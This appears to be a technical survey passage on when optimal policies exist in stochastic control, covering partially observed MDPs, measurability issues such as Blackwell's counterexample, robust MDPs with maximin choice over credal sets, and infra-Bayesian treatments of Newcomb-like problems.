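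Many real sensors violate the total-variation condition. An alarm that sounds at 100 degrees is silent at 99.999, so the distribution of its readings jumps at 100. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review a second set of conditions that allows such sensors. The readings may change abruptly with the hidden state, provided that the agent's actions don't affect the sensor and the state's own transitions are continuous in total variation, as they are if noise with a continuous density is added to a continuous motion. Under either set of conditions, an optimal policy exists for discounted costs if the action set is compact and the costs are bounded and continuous. In Yu's example, the agent controls the sensor directly and the hidden state has no noise.

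Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa (2026), in *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations*, study sensors that report only which of finitely many regions the hidden state is in. Alarms, rounded measurements and readings cut off at the end of a scale work this way. They take the reported region and the belief about where the hidden state lies within it as the new state, and give conditions under which a stationary optimal policy exists.

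Kara and Yüksel report that, for long-run average costs, an optimal policy exists and has the same average cost from every starting point if the next state depends only weakly on the current one. They also report that if belief transitions are merely weakly continuous, an optimal policy still exists for bounded continuous costs and compact action sets, but perhaps only for some initial beliefs.

When the hidden state is continuous, the belief is an entire probability distribution, which makes it awkward to base a policy on. Kara and Yüksel show that a policy based on the last N observations and actions can be nearly as good if old information fades quickly. They measure the fading by α = (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(Q)), where δ(T) is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and δ(Q) is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions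 in any two states. For finitely many actions and observations, costs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the expected loss is at most 4αᴺ/(1 − γ)². If δ(T) = 0.7 and δ(Q) = 0.5, then α = 0.45. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost can reach 10, and the bound on the loss is about 0.14 for N = 10 and below 0.0001 for N = 20.

Continuity of beliefs also justifies replacing the belief space with a finite grid, since the loss goes to zero as the grid gets finer. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) uses the total-variation condition to justify this replacement in a model originally formulated in continuous time.

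### Policies without a value

The value of a policy is an average over everything the agent might observe. If observations are continuous, this average is an integral, and some functions have no integral. Suppose an agent observes a number x, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and presses a button exactly when x belongs to a certain set. The axiom of choice implies that some sets cannot consistently be assigned a probability. If the agent uses such a set, its probability of pressing the button is undefined, and so is the policy's value. A policy must therefore be measurable, which roughly means that the set of observations leading to any given range of actions has a probability.

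These measurability problems do not arise when the alphabets of actions and percepts are finite, because there are then only countably many finite histories, and every function on a countable set is measurable. Every policy has a value if the utility is a bounded, measurable function of the infinite history, such as a discounted sum of bounded rewards. Shreve and Bertsekas (1978) likewise note in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* that countability removes all such difficulties.

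If there are countably many actions, the agent can list them and, in each state, take the first one that is within ε of the supremum. This rule is measurable if the rewards and transition probabilities are, even if there are uncountably many states. If there are uncountably many states and uncountably many actions, there may be no measurable rule that picks an action within ε of the supremum in every state.

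### Blackwell's counterexample

The usual measurable sets are the Borel sets, which we can build from intervals, or from rectangles in the plane, by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A function is Borel measurable if, for every Borel set, the inputs it maps into that set also form a Borel set. David Blackwell showed in *Discounted dynamic programming* (1965) that requiring rewards, transition probabilities and policies all to be Borel measurable doesn't work, although it would be a natural requirement.

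In the example Light describes, states and actions are both numbers from 0 to 1, so each pair (s, a) of a state and an action is a point in a square. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the point lies in a certain Borel set B and 0 otherwise. The highest reward it can get in state s is therefore 1 if some action puts the point in B, and 0 if none does. The set E of states in which some action does is the projection of B onto the axis of states.

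The shadow of a Borel set need not be a Borel set. *Random Variables with Measurability Constraints with Application to Opportunistic Scheduling* (2022) credits this discovery to Mikhail Souslin. For each action a, the states s with (s, a) in B form a Borel set, and E is the union of these sets over all actions. But there are uncountably many actions, and Borel sets are closed only under countable unions. Blackwell chose a B whose shadow is not Borel. The optimal value function, which is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, is therefore not Borel measurable, although the reward is.

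No Borel measurable policy is close to optimal in every state. Suppose a deterministic policy f came within 1/2 of the optimal value in every state. Then f would earn 1 in every state of E. No action earns 1 outside E, so E would be exactly the set of states s for which (s, f(s)) lies in B. If f were Borel measurable, that set would be Borel, which contradicts the choice of B.

Randomising makes no difference. Under a Borel measurable randomised policy, the probability of hitting B is a Borel measurable function of the state. If the policy came within 1/2 of the optimal value everywhere, this probability would be at least 1/2 on E and 0 elsewhere, so E would again be Borel.

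The supremum is attained in every state here, because the agent has an action that earns 1 in each state of E, and all actions are equally good outside E. But no Borel measurable rule selects an optimal action in every state.

Upper semicontinuous rewards and compact action sets prevent the problem. If B is a closed set in the square, its projection onto the state axis is also closed, because any sequence of points in B whose states converge has a subsequence that converges to a point of B. The conditions that guarantee a best action in each state therefore also guarantee that a Borel measurable policy can choose it, as Light notes for the upper semicontinuous case.

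### Ignoring states of probability zero

One response was to accept Borel policies that are not close to optimal in some states. Shreve and Bertsekas credit results of this kind to Blackwell and Ralph Strauch, who published on the subject in 1965 and 1966. For any probability distribution p over the starting state, there is a Borel measurable policy that is p-ε-optimal, meaning that its value is within ε of the optimal value in all states except a set that has probability zero under p.

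Failures of probability zero do not lower the agent's expected reward, just as with a policy that is optimal only from the start. But the exceptional states depend on p. In Blackwell's counterexample, every Borel policy fails in some state of E and would do badly if the agent were certain to start there.

The other response was to allow more policies. Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin (1974) used the analytic sets, a larger class than the Borel sets that also includes their projections. They showed that the optimal reward over n moves is a semi-analytic function, meaning that the states where it exceeds any given level form an analytic set. They also showed that for every ε > 0 there is an ε-optimal strategy that is measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets.

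Four years later, Shreve and Bertsekas considered an even larger class, the universally measurable policies. They showed that these policies can be optimal or nearly optimal in *every* state, so p-optimality is no longer needed. Their paper covers finite horizons. Their book *Stochastic Optimal Control*, published the same year, also covers infinite ones, and later work still relies on its framework.

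### How universally measurable policies work

| Class | Which sets belong to it | Are shadows of its sets safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Borel | Those built from intervals by complements and countable unions | No, a shadow may not be Borel |
| Analytic | Images of Borel sets under Borel measurable functions | Yes, a shadow is again analytic |
| Universally measurable | Those that, for every probability distribution, differ from some Borel set only within a set of probability zero | Yes, if the original set is analytic |

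Every Borel set is analytic, and every analytic set is universally measurable. Every probability distribution assigns an unambiguous probability to each universally measurable set. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) points out that the integral of a universally measurable function is well defined even if the function is not Borel measurable. Universally measurable policies therefore have values in the ordinary sense, provided rewards satisfy the usual bounds.

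The central tool is the Jankov–von Neumann selection theorem, which Yu (2022) states in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*. If D is an analytic set of pairs (s, a), then there is a function φ that gives, for every s that appears in some pair in D, an action φ(s) with (s, φ(s)) in D. This function is measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets, so it is universally measurable.

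We can use the theorem to construct an ε-optimal choice. Suppose that Q(s, a) lies between 0 and 1, and that the pairs (s, a) with Q(s, a) above any level form an analytic set. Let V(s) be the supremum of Q(s, a) over a.

1. Divide the range of values into levels 0, ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on.
2. For each level kε, let D be the set of pairs with Q(s, a) > kε. Its shadow is the set of states with V(s) > kε, since the supremum exceeds a level exactly when some action does.
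3. The selection theorem gives a function φₖ that picks an action worth more than kε in each of these states.
4. In states where V(s) is above kε but at most (k + 1)ε, use φₖ. The action it picks is worth more than kε, so it is within ε of V(s). Where V(s) is 0, use any fixed action.

The states in step 4 form the difference of two analytic sets, so the combined rule is universally measurable. A refinement that Yu describes also picks a maximising action in every state that has one. So in Blackwell's counterexample, some universally measurable policy is optimal in every state.

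For an agent that acts forever, the construction must work with the optimal value function in place of V after every step. Light's proof applies T only to bounded functions whose upper level sets are analytic. Taking expectations over the next state and suprema over actions both preserve this property, so the fixed point has it too. Therefore, if a discounted MDP has Borel measurable transitions and bounded rewards with analytic upper level sets, then for every ε > 0 it has a stationary, universally measurable policy that is ε-optimal in every state. The result requires no continuity, but it does not guarantee that a best action exists, so an agent that names whole numbers still has only ε-optimal policies.

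### When no Borel policy exists at all

If the available actions depend on the state, there may be no Borel measurable policy at all. A policy then has to choose, for each state s, an action a such that (s, a) is in the set of permitted pairs. This can be impossible for a Borel measurable function even if that set is Borel and every state has a permitted action. Yu cites Blackwell's 1968 paper *A Borel set not containing a graph* for this result.

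*A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (2013) adds that randomising doesn't help, because a theorem of Blackwell and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski would turn a randomised Borel policy into a deterministic one. It also lists conditions that guarantee a Borel policy, such as the set of permitted actions being closed in every state and varying measurably from state to state. A universally measurable policy exists whenever the set of permitted state-action pairs is analytic, by the selection theorem.

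These examples need sets much stranger than those used in engineering, so they are little reason to avoid Borel policies in practice, but they matter for general theorems. When states and actions are continuous, a proof that starts "take an ε-optimal policy" is incomplete unless it specifies the class of policies and shows that the class contains an ε-optimal one.

### Average costs

Long-run averages are harder to analyze because the contraction argument depends on discounting. *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion* (Yu, 2019) considers nonnegative costs, as well as unbounded costs whose growth the dynamics limit. In both cases, there is a universally measurable ε-optimal policy that chooses actions based on the time, the current state and the initial state. Yu notes that, without further assumptions, known counterexamples rule out any stronger conclusion,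 such as the existence of a stationary ε-optimal policy.

Stationary policies become available if there are a constant g, equal to the optimal average cost, and a function h of the state such that, in every state s,

g + h(s) ≥ inf over a of { c(s, a) + E[h(next state)] },

where c is the cost of a step. This is the average cost optimality inequality. If the agent always takes an action within ε of the infimum, then adding the inequality over n steps bounds its expected total cost by n(g + ε) + h(first state) − E[h(state after n steps)]. If h is bounded below, dividing by n and letting n grow shows that the average cost is at most g + ε.

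Most proofs of the inequality assume compactness and continuity. Yu's 2020 paper replaces them with a majorisation condition, under which a single finite measure bounds the transition probabilities from each state, for all actions in a selected set. The proof lets the discount factor tend to 1 and needs certain functions to converge uniformly. By Egoroff's theorem, functions that converge at every point converge uniformly outside a set of arbitrarily small measure. The bound ensures that the agent is unlikely to enter that set, whichever of the selected actions it takes. The result covers systems with abrupt changes in costs and dynamics.

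Measurability is even harder to establish when the agent faces an opponent. To choose the policy with the best worst case, the agent must minimise its maximum loss over the opponent's choices. This involves projections of complements of analytic sets, and the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that all such projections are universally measurable. Yu (2022) therefore assumes another axiom, analytic determinacy, to prove that universally measurable ε-optimal policies exist for a class of these problems.

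## Worst-case choice over sets of probabilities

An agent may not know enough to give every percept a probability. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, and the agent has no information about how many are red. A credal set represents the agent's knowledge by including every probability distribution the agent cannot rule out, which here means every chance of red from 0 to 1. If the agent learns that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to chances from 0 to 1/4. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) uses the standard definition, which goes back to Isaac Levi and Peter Walley. It also requires the set to be closed and convex, so the set contains the limits and mixtures of its members.

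With a credal set, each policy has a range of expected utilities instead of a single value. Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest. Vanessa Kosoy, in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), compares it to imagining that an adversary selects the distribution. For example, suppose the agent can bet on the colour of the next ball, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, or take 0.4 for certain:

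| Option | Expected payoff if the chance of red is p | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | p | 0 |
| Bet on black | 1 − p | 0 |
| Take the certain payment | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose the colour | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Randomising can therefore help a maximin agent, although it never helps an agent that knows the probabilities and remembers its history. For each p, the coin toss earns the average of the two bets, but the bets do worst at different values of p, so the worst case of the average is better than the average of the worst cases. Randomising helps only if the imagined adversary has to choose p before the coin lands.

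Adding mixtures of distributions to the set makes no difference to maximin, because a mixture's expected utility is never below the lowest expected utility among the distributions it mixes. If the utility function is continuous, adding limits makes no difference either.

### Why the worst case preserves existence

In a robust MDP, the agent does not know the transition probabilities exactly, only that they belong to some uncertainty set. In the November 2026 lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Julien Grand-Clément proves that a discounted robust MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy in the maximin sense.

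Let R(π, P) be the expected discounted reward of policy π under transition probabilities P, and let W(π) be the infimum of R(π, P) over the uncertainty set. The proof has three steps:

1. For each fixed P, R(π, P) is continuous in π. This is the earlier result for a single environment.
2. W is upper semicontinuous. Suppose policies πₙ converge to π. For any ε > 0, the uncertainty set contains some P with R(π, P) < W(π) + ε. Since W is an infimum, W(πₙ) ≤ R(πₙ, P), and the right-hand side converges to R(π, P). The limit superior of W(πₙ) is therefore at most W(π) + ε. This holds for every ε, so it is at most W(π).
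3. The space of policies is compact, and an upper semicontinuous function on a compact space has a maximum.

The uncertainty set can be any non-empty set and does not have to be compact, convex or closed. Compactness affects only whether the adversary has a worst choice. Since R is also continuous in P, a compact uncertainty set contains transition probabilities that attain each policy's worst case. For an example where the set is not compact, suppose a risky action earns 1 with an unknown probability above 0.3, and a safe action earns 0.4. The risky action's worst case is 0.3, which no permitted probability attains, but the safe action is still optimal.

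Steps 2 and 3 do not depend on the MDP. They apply to any set of environments if the agent has finitely many actions and percepts and its expected utility in each environment is upper semicontinuous in the policy. For example, some policy maximises the worst-case probability of keeping a vase intact forever, because the probability of keeping it intact in each environment is upper semicontinuous in the policy.

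### Why the best case may not

Under maximax, the opposite of maximin, the agent chooses the policy with the highest best-case value. Such a policy may not exist even if every environment has an optimal policy. Suppose that in environment n the agent earns 1 − 1/n if it first presses a button at step n, and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. The agent does not know n. Its utility uₙ depends only on the first n steps, so it is continuous, and pressing first at step n is optimal in environment n.

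An agent that first presses at step t has a best case of 1 − 1/t, and one that never presses has a best case of 0. This is the original button example again, so no policy is optimal. Randomising does not help, because if pₙ is the probability of first pressing at step n, the best case is the largest value of pₙ(1 − 1/n), which is below 1.

Under maximin, by contrast, every policy is optimal. The probabilities pₙ tend to 0 because their sum is at most 1, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and maximin gives the agent no basis for choosing among them.

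The difference arises because a supremum of continuous functions is only lower semicontinuous, so it cannot jump up at a limit of policies but can drop, as it does at "never press". An infimum of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous, so it cannot drop in this way, though it can jump up.

Maximax does have an optimum if every environment uses the same discount factor and the same bound on rewards, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. Two deterministic policies that agree for H steps then differ in value by at most rₘₐₓγᴴ/(1 − γ) in every environment. For randomised policies, the first H steps have finitely many histories, and a small enough change in the action probabilities after them also has a small effect in every environment. The value functions are therefore equicontinuous, meaning that for any ε, each policy has a neighbourhood where every value function stays within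 ε of its value at that policy. Their supremum and infimum then also stay within ε, so both are continuous and both rules have optimal policies. In the button problem with unknown n and γ = 0.9, for instance, pressing at step 4 is again best.

The discount factor γ must be the same in all environments. Suppose the agent knows that pressing at step t pays 1 − 1/t, but knows only that γ is below 1. The best-case value of pressing at step t is the supremum of γᵗ⁻¹(1 − 1/t) over all γ below 1, which is 1 − 1/t, so maximax again has no optimum. Maximin still has an optimum because the value is continuous for each γ separately.

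### When the best policy has to learn

In an ordinary discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, the agent can act optimally without using its history. Grand-Clément gives an example, with only two possible sets of transition probabilities, in which a maximin agent needs its history to act optimally.

From the starting state, one action always leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0. The agent does not know which action is the good one. After either action, it returns to the start and chooses again. Rewards arrive at every second step, so with γ = 0.9 an agent that knew the good action would earn 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74.

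| Policy | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Always take the same action | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin every time | 2.37 |
| Take one particular action first, then whichever action turned out to be good | 3.84 |
| Toss a coin the first time, then take whichever action turned out to be good | 4.29 |

A policy that doesn't depend on results cannot guarantee a reward above 2.37, even if it can depend on the time step. Whatever probabilities it uses at each step, its rewards in the two cases add up to 4.74, so at least one of them is 2.37 or less.

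The last policy in the table is optimal. Any first choice is right in exactly one of the two cases, so its average reward over them is 1/2, and no later choice can earn more than 1. Therefore no policy's average can exceed 4.29, and a policy's worst case cannot exceed its average.

The result changes if the uncertainty set also contains intermediate transition probabilities, under which the first action leads to the good state with some probability p between 0 and 1 and the second does so with probability 1 − p. At p = 1/2, the two actions have the same effect, so every policy earns 2.37. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss at every step also earns 2.37 for every p, so this stationary policy is optimal and learning does not improve the worst case.

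Making the set of transition probabilities convex therefore changes the problem, although making a credal set convex does not. An equal mixture of two distributions over histories describes a single coin toss before step 1 that decides which action is good from then on. Transition probabilities with p = 1/2 describe a new coin toss at every visit, so the agent has nothing to learn.

As in any discounted problem, an agent that only needs to be nearly optimal can act arbitrarily after finitely many steps, so it can also stop learning then.

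The existence proof also gives little help in finding or describing an optimal policy. Grand-Clément gives a robust MDP with two states and two actions in which every input is rational, but the best stationary policy takes one action with the irrational probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. For general uncertainty sets, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case value is below a threshold can be NP-hard. The notes prove this by a reduction from the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Neither problem arises in ordinary finite MDPs, which linear programming can solve.

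### Before and after the agent knows where it is

In a robust MDP, a single history-dependent policy can be optimal from every fixed starting state, but there may be no policy that is also optimal for every probability distribution over starting states.

In Grand-Clément's example, only the first reward counts, and it depends on an unknown number p between 0 and 1. In state A, the agent's best action is worth 1 − p, and its only other action is always worth −1. In state B, a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one is worth 2p − 1. An agent that starts in B has to consider p = 0, where the risky action is worth −1, so its only optimal policy is to take the safe action.

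Now suppose that a fair coin decides between A and B, and that in B the agent plays safe with probability y. Its expected reward is

½(1 − p) + ½(1 − y)(2p − 1).

This is y/2 if p = 0 and (1 − y)/2 if p = 1, and it lies between these for other values of p. The worst case is highest at y = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Always playing safe in B guarantees only 0, because at p = 1 the agent earns nothing in either state. Hedging does better because a high p is bad for the agent in A but good for the risky action in B.

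An agent that chose this policy before the coin toss has a reason to abandon it afterwards. If the agent is in B and recomputes the worst case from there, it prefers to play safe with certainty. With a single known environment, it would have no such reason, because switching to a better policy after a history with positive probability would also raise the value at the start. Under maximin, the switch can also change which distribution is worst, so an improvement after one history can lower the worst-case value at the start.

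Whether the agent changes its mind depends on how it updates its credal set. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* lists several update rules. One of them, the generalised Bayes rule, conditions each distribution in the set on what the agent has observed. This discards state A, so the agent changes its mind. The agent can avoid this by remembering, for each p, the ½(1 − p) it expected from A. In state B it then still maximises the worst case of the whole expression, and y = 1/2 remains optimal.

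### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel built this kind of update into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making in which hypotheses are credal sets or generalisations of them. They developed it for agents whose environment is too complex to be among their hypotheses. A credal set can specify one property of the environment and leave everything else open. If the real environment has that property, the policy's worst-case value over the set is a lower bound on its value in that environment.

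The simplest hypotheses in the theory are crisp causal laws. Take any set of environments. A policy π and an environment μ together determine a probability distribution μ^π over infinite histories. The law generated by the set maps each policy π to the credal set

Λ(π) = the closed convex hull of all the distributions μ^π,

which is the smallest closed and convex set that contains them. "Crisp" means that a distribution is either in the set or not. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also defines fuzzy laws, in which a distribution can belong to the set to a degree.

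Infra-Bayesian work often uses losses between 0 and 1 and minimises the worst-case expected loss, which is the same as maximin with utility equal to 1 minus the loss. If there are finitely many actions and observations and the utility u is a continuous function of the infinite history, then the set of optimal policies is closed and non-empty. The proof for deterministic policies is as follows:

1. *The credal set varies continuously with the policy.* If πₙ converge to π, then for any T they eventually agree with π for the first T steps. From then on, every environment gives each history of length T the same probability under πₙ as under π. The distributions μ^πₙ and μ^π can therefore differ only in what happens after step T, in all environments at once. So each member of Λ(πₙ) is close to a member of Λ(π), and the other way round. This is convergence in the Hausdorff distance between sets.
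2. *The worst case is attained.* Infinite histories form a compact space, so probability distributions over them do too, under weak convergence. Λ(π) is a closed subset and is therefore compact. The expected value of u is continuous in the distribution, so some member of Λ(π) minimises it.
3. *The worst-case value cannot drop at a limit.* Let m be the worst distribution in Λ(π). By step 1, there are distributions mₙ in Λ(πₙ) that converge to m. The worst case for πₙ is at most the expected utility under mₙ, which converges to the worst case for π.
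4. *The worst-case value cannot jump up at a limit either.* Let mₙ now be the worst distribution in Λ(πₙ). By compactness, any subsequence has a further subsequence that converges to some m, which belongs to Λ(π) by step 1. The worst case for π is at most the expected utility under m, so it is at most the limit of the worst cases along that subsequence.
5. *There is a closed set of maximisers.* The worst-case value is continuous on the compact space of policies, so it has a maximum. If optimal policies converge, their limit has the same value by continuity and is also optimal.

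Steps 1 to 3 are enough to prove that an optimal policy exists. For a law generated by a set of environments, the shorter argument about infima proves this too. The longer proof gives full continuity and extends to a utility function that varies continuously with the policy. It also covers an agent that has a prior over countably many laws and maximises the average of the laws' worst-case values.

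Infra-Bayesian agents are restricted to deterministic policies, but they can still use the coin toss that helped with the urn by treating the random device as part of the environment. The agent's action is to choose a probability distribution, and the percept includes the result of the draw. This makes the action set infinite but still compact, and allows hypotheses in which the device is biased or someone has tampered with it.

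### Predictors and Nirvana

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the boxes depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. To include such cases, Kosoy and Appel use belief functions, which map each policy to a set of generalised distributions over histories. A crisp causal law is a belief function, but in other belief functions the set can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do much later or in situations that never arise.

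Discounting no longer guarantees an optimal policy. Suppose a perfect predictor examines the agent's policy before step 1. If the agent will first press a button at step t, the predictor pays it 1 at step 1 with probability 1 − 1/t, and if the agent will never press, it gets nothing. The payment always comes at step 1, so discounting does not reduce it. Pressing later is always better and never pressing is worst, so no policy is optimal.

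Kosoy and Appel rule out such cases by requiring the credal set to vary continuously with the policy in the Hausdorff distance, a condition that a crisp causal law satisfies automatically. Changing what the agent does in the distant future can then have only a small effect on what happens now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the condition allows a predictor that fills the box if the agent will take only that box for the next 100 rounds, but not one that fills it only if the agent will do so forever.

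This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the forbidden version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is optimal. Policies that take one box until round n and then take both converge to it as n grows. The value jumps up at the limit, which doesn't prevent an optimal policy from existing, whereas in the button version the value drops at the limit.

Belief functions are hard to picture, so Kosoy and Appel also represent them as sets of ordinary environments. Each environment has one built-in prediction of what the agent will do. If the agent ever acts against that prediction, it enters an imaginary state called Nirvana, which counts as infinite reward. A maximin agent ignores any environment in which it might reach Nirvana, because that environment cannot be the worst, and this leaves only environments with correct predictions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore expects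 a million if it takes one box and a thousand if it takes both.

The infinite reward breaks the continuity that the existence proof relies on. In an environment with the prediction that the agent never presses, any policy that eventually presses reaches Nirvana and has infinite value, however late the press, while the policy that never presses has value 0. As the press is delayed indefinitely, the value stays infinite but drops to 0 at the limit, so the value in this environment is not upper semicontinuous, and neither is the infimum over all the environments.

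We could instead let Nirvana pay an ordinary reward of 1 at every step from then on. With discounting, reaching it very late is then worth almost nothing, so the value in each environment is continuous and an optimal policy exists. But the representation is no longer accurate. With γ = 0.9, Nirvana is worth 10 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ if the agent reaches it at step t, and the two versions give these worst-case values for the button:

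| First press at step | Nirvana worth infinity | Nirvana worth 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 23 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 24 | 0.958 | 0.886 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

The middle column gives the true values and has no maximum. In the last column, pressing at step 23 is optimal. If the agent presses later, the worst environment is one with a false prediction that it never presses, because the reward for refuting that prediction comes too late to make up for the missing payment. Kosoy and Appel accept the infinite reward in their first treatment because a finite reward can fail for predictions about distant or very improbable events.

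They therefore apply the continuity condition only to the distributions in which Nirvana has probability zero. If the policy changes slightly, the adversary must be able to find a similar distribution that still avoids Nirvana. They also have to be careful about limits. Suppose a predictor with a small error rate leaves a transparent box empty because it falsely predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the box full. The agent can refute the prediction only if the predictor errs and fills the box anyway. At every positive error rate, the agent has some chance of reaching Nirvana, so its value is infinite. At an error rate of zero, it never sees a full box and collects only the dollar in the other box.

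Adding limits to a credal set is harmless when utilities are continuous, but here it adds an environment far worse than those that converge to it. One of Kosoy and Appel's solutions is to record whether Nirvana is possible even when its probability is zero, and to treat distributions that differ on this as far apart.

A later version of the theory replaces Hausdorff continuity with a weaker condition, under which the worst-case expected value of every continuous utility function is lower semicontinuous in the policy. This condition does not guarantee an optimal policy. Suppose we change the button problem so that the predictor may either pay or not pay an agent that never presses. The credal set at "never press" then includes the limit of the nearby distributions, in which the predictor pays for certain, so worst-case values never jump up there and the weaker condition holds. But never pressing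 still has a worst case of 0, and pressing at step t is still worth 1 − 1/t, so no policy is optimal. The opposite condition, that the adversary can nearly do to nearby policies whatever it can do to the limiting policy, would be enough to guarantee an optimal policy.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces Nirvana with missing probability. If an action contradicts the prediction, that branch loses its probability, and the missing probability counts as zero loss. The paper's problems have finitely many episodes of fixed length, so there are finitely many policies and one of them is always optimal. In an endless problem, a contradiction would cancel the loss no matter how late it came, so the value could drop at a limit, as it does with infinite Nirvana.

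### Other rules for choosing

Kosoy also considers replacing maximin with other rules that score a policy by its credal set, and remarks that the score usually has to be at least upper semicontinuous for an optimal policy to exist. One such rule gives weight w to the best case and 1 − w to the worst. In the undiscounted problem with unknown n, the worst case is always 0, so pressing at step t scores w(1 − 1/t). For any w above 0, this score increases with t, so no policy is optimal. With a common discount factor, the best-case and worst-case values are both continuous, and an optimal policy exists for every w. Kosoy is mainly interested in which of these rules allow an agent to learn, which is a separate question from whether an optimal policy exists.

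Two older rules do not reduce the credal set to a single score. A policy is maximal if no other policy is better by some fixed margin under every distribution in the set. It is E-admissible if it is optimal under at least one distribution in the set. Walley and Levi respectively are the best-known advocates of these rules. For the urn without the coin toss, the rules permit different options:

| Option | Maximin | Maximal | E-admissible |
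|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bet on black | No | Yes | Yes |
| Take 0.4 for certain | Yes | Yes | No |

The certain payment is not E-admissible because, for every p, at least one of the bets is worth at least 0.5. It is maximal because neither bet beats it for every p. Once the agent can toss a coin for an expected value of 0.5, the certain payment is no longer maximal. More generally, if the agent can randomise freely, the credal set is convex and compact, and expected utility is continuous in the distribution, then the minimax theorem implies that E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options.

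Every E-admissible policy is maximal, since no policy can beat it under the distribution for which it is optimal. Every maximin policy is also maximal, because a policy that beat it by a fixed margin under every distribution would have a better worst case.

An E-admissible policy exists if at least one distribution in the set has an optimal policy. In the undiscounted problem with unknown n, pressing at step 5 is E-admissible because it is optimal if n = 5, although maximax has no optimum. If the set contains only the original button environment, no policy is E-admissible or maximal, because pressing at step t is worse than pressing at step t + 1, and never pressing is worse than pressing at any step after step 1.

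Matthias Troffaes, who compared these rules, showed that optimal choices exist when the set of options is compact and upper semicontinuity holds. Under these assumptions, for any policy π there is also a maximal policy that is at least as good under every distribution. The policies at least as good as π under every distribution form a closed set by upper semicontinuity, and this set is compact because the full set of options is. Fix any distribution and choose a policy in this set that does best under it. If another policy beat this one under every distribution, it would also belong to the set and do better under the fixed distribution, contradicting the choice.

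These rules guarantee much less than maximin. When the agent does not know which of two actions leads to the good state, always taking the first action is E-admissible because it is optimal if that action leads there. If the action does not lead there, the agent earns nothing forever. The maximin policy is to toss a coin once and then learn. This is not optimal in either case alone, so it is E-admissible only if the credal set also includes mixtures of the two cases, such as the one that gives each probability 1/2. Requiring credal sets to be convex can therefore make the maximin policy E-admissible, although it makes no difference to maximin itself.

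## Worst-case choice with long-run average rewards

A maximin agent with discounted rewards and finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy. The proof requires the value in each environment to be at least upper semicontinuous in the policy, a property that long-run averages often lack. Whether an average-optimal policy exists then depends on how the unknown transition probabilities are linked. *Beyond discounted returns* develops most of the theory for finite robust MDPs.

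### Linked and separate unknowns

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its choices for other states. Formally, the set is a product of sets Uₛ, one for each state s, where Uₛ contains the permitted transition probabilities for all the actions in s together. The uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if each Uₛ is also a product over actions, so that the adversary's choice for one action doesn't restrict its choice for another.

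The earlier problem in which the agent must learn which of two actions leads to a good state is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, because if one action leads to the bad state, the other must lead to the good one. An sa-rectangular version would also have to allow both actions to lead to the bad state.

An sa-rectangular adversary can respond to the agent's action, while an s-rectangular one must commit before it knows the action. Under discounting, the difference is small because compact, convex uncertainty sets of either kind have a stationary optimal policy, though it may have to randomise if the set is only s-rectangular. Unless stated otherwise, the adversary below chooses the transition probabilities only once.

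### A worst case that the adversary can only approach

Long-run averages can also leave the adversary without a best choice. In an example from *Beyond discounted returns*, the agent has only one action, so only the adversary has a choice. At each step, the process leaves its starting state with probability α, moving to a bad state with probability β and to a neutral state with probability α − β. It then stays forever in whichever state it reaches. The bad state gives −1 per step, and the other two states give 0. The adversary may choose any α and β between 0 and 1 that satisfy β ≤ α(1 − α).

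If α is positive, the process eventually leaves, and it ends in the bad state with probability β/α. The long-run average reward is therefore −β/α, which equals −(1 − α) for the most harmful β.

| α | Lowest long-run average |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0 | 0 |

The uncertainty set is compact, convex and sa-rectangular, but no choice attains the infimum of −1. The adversary is in the same position as the agent with the undiscounted button, because a slower departure is always better for it but never departing is worst.

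With a discount factor γ, a worst case does exist, at α = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − γ). This α is about 0.09 for γ = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ = 0.9999. As γ tends to 1, the worst cases converge to α = 0, which does the agent no harm, so using their limit as the worst case for average rewards would be misleading.

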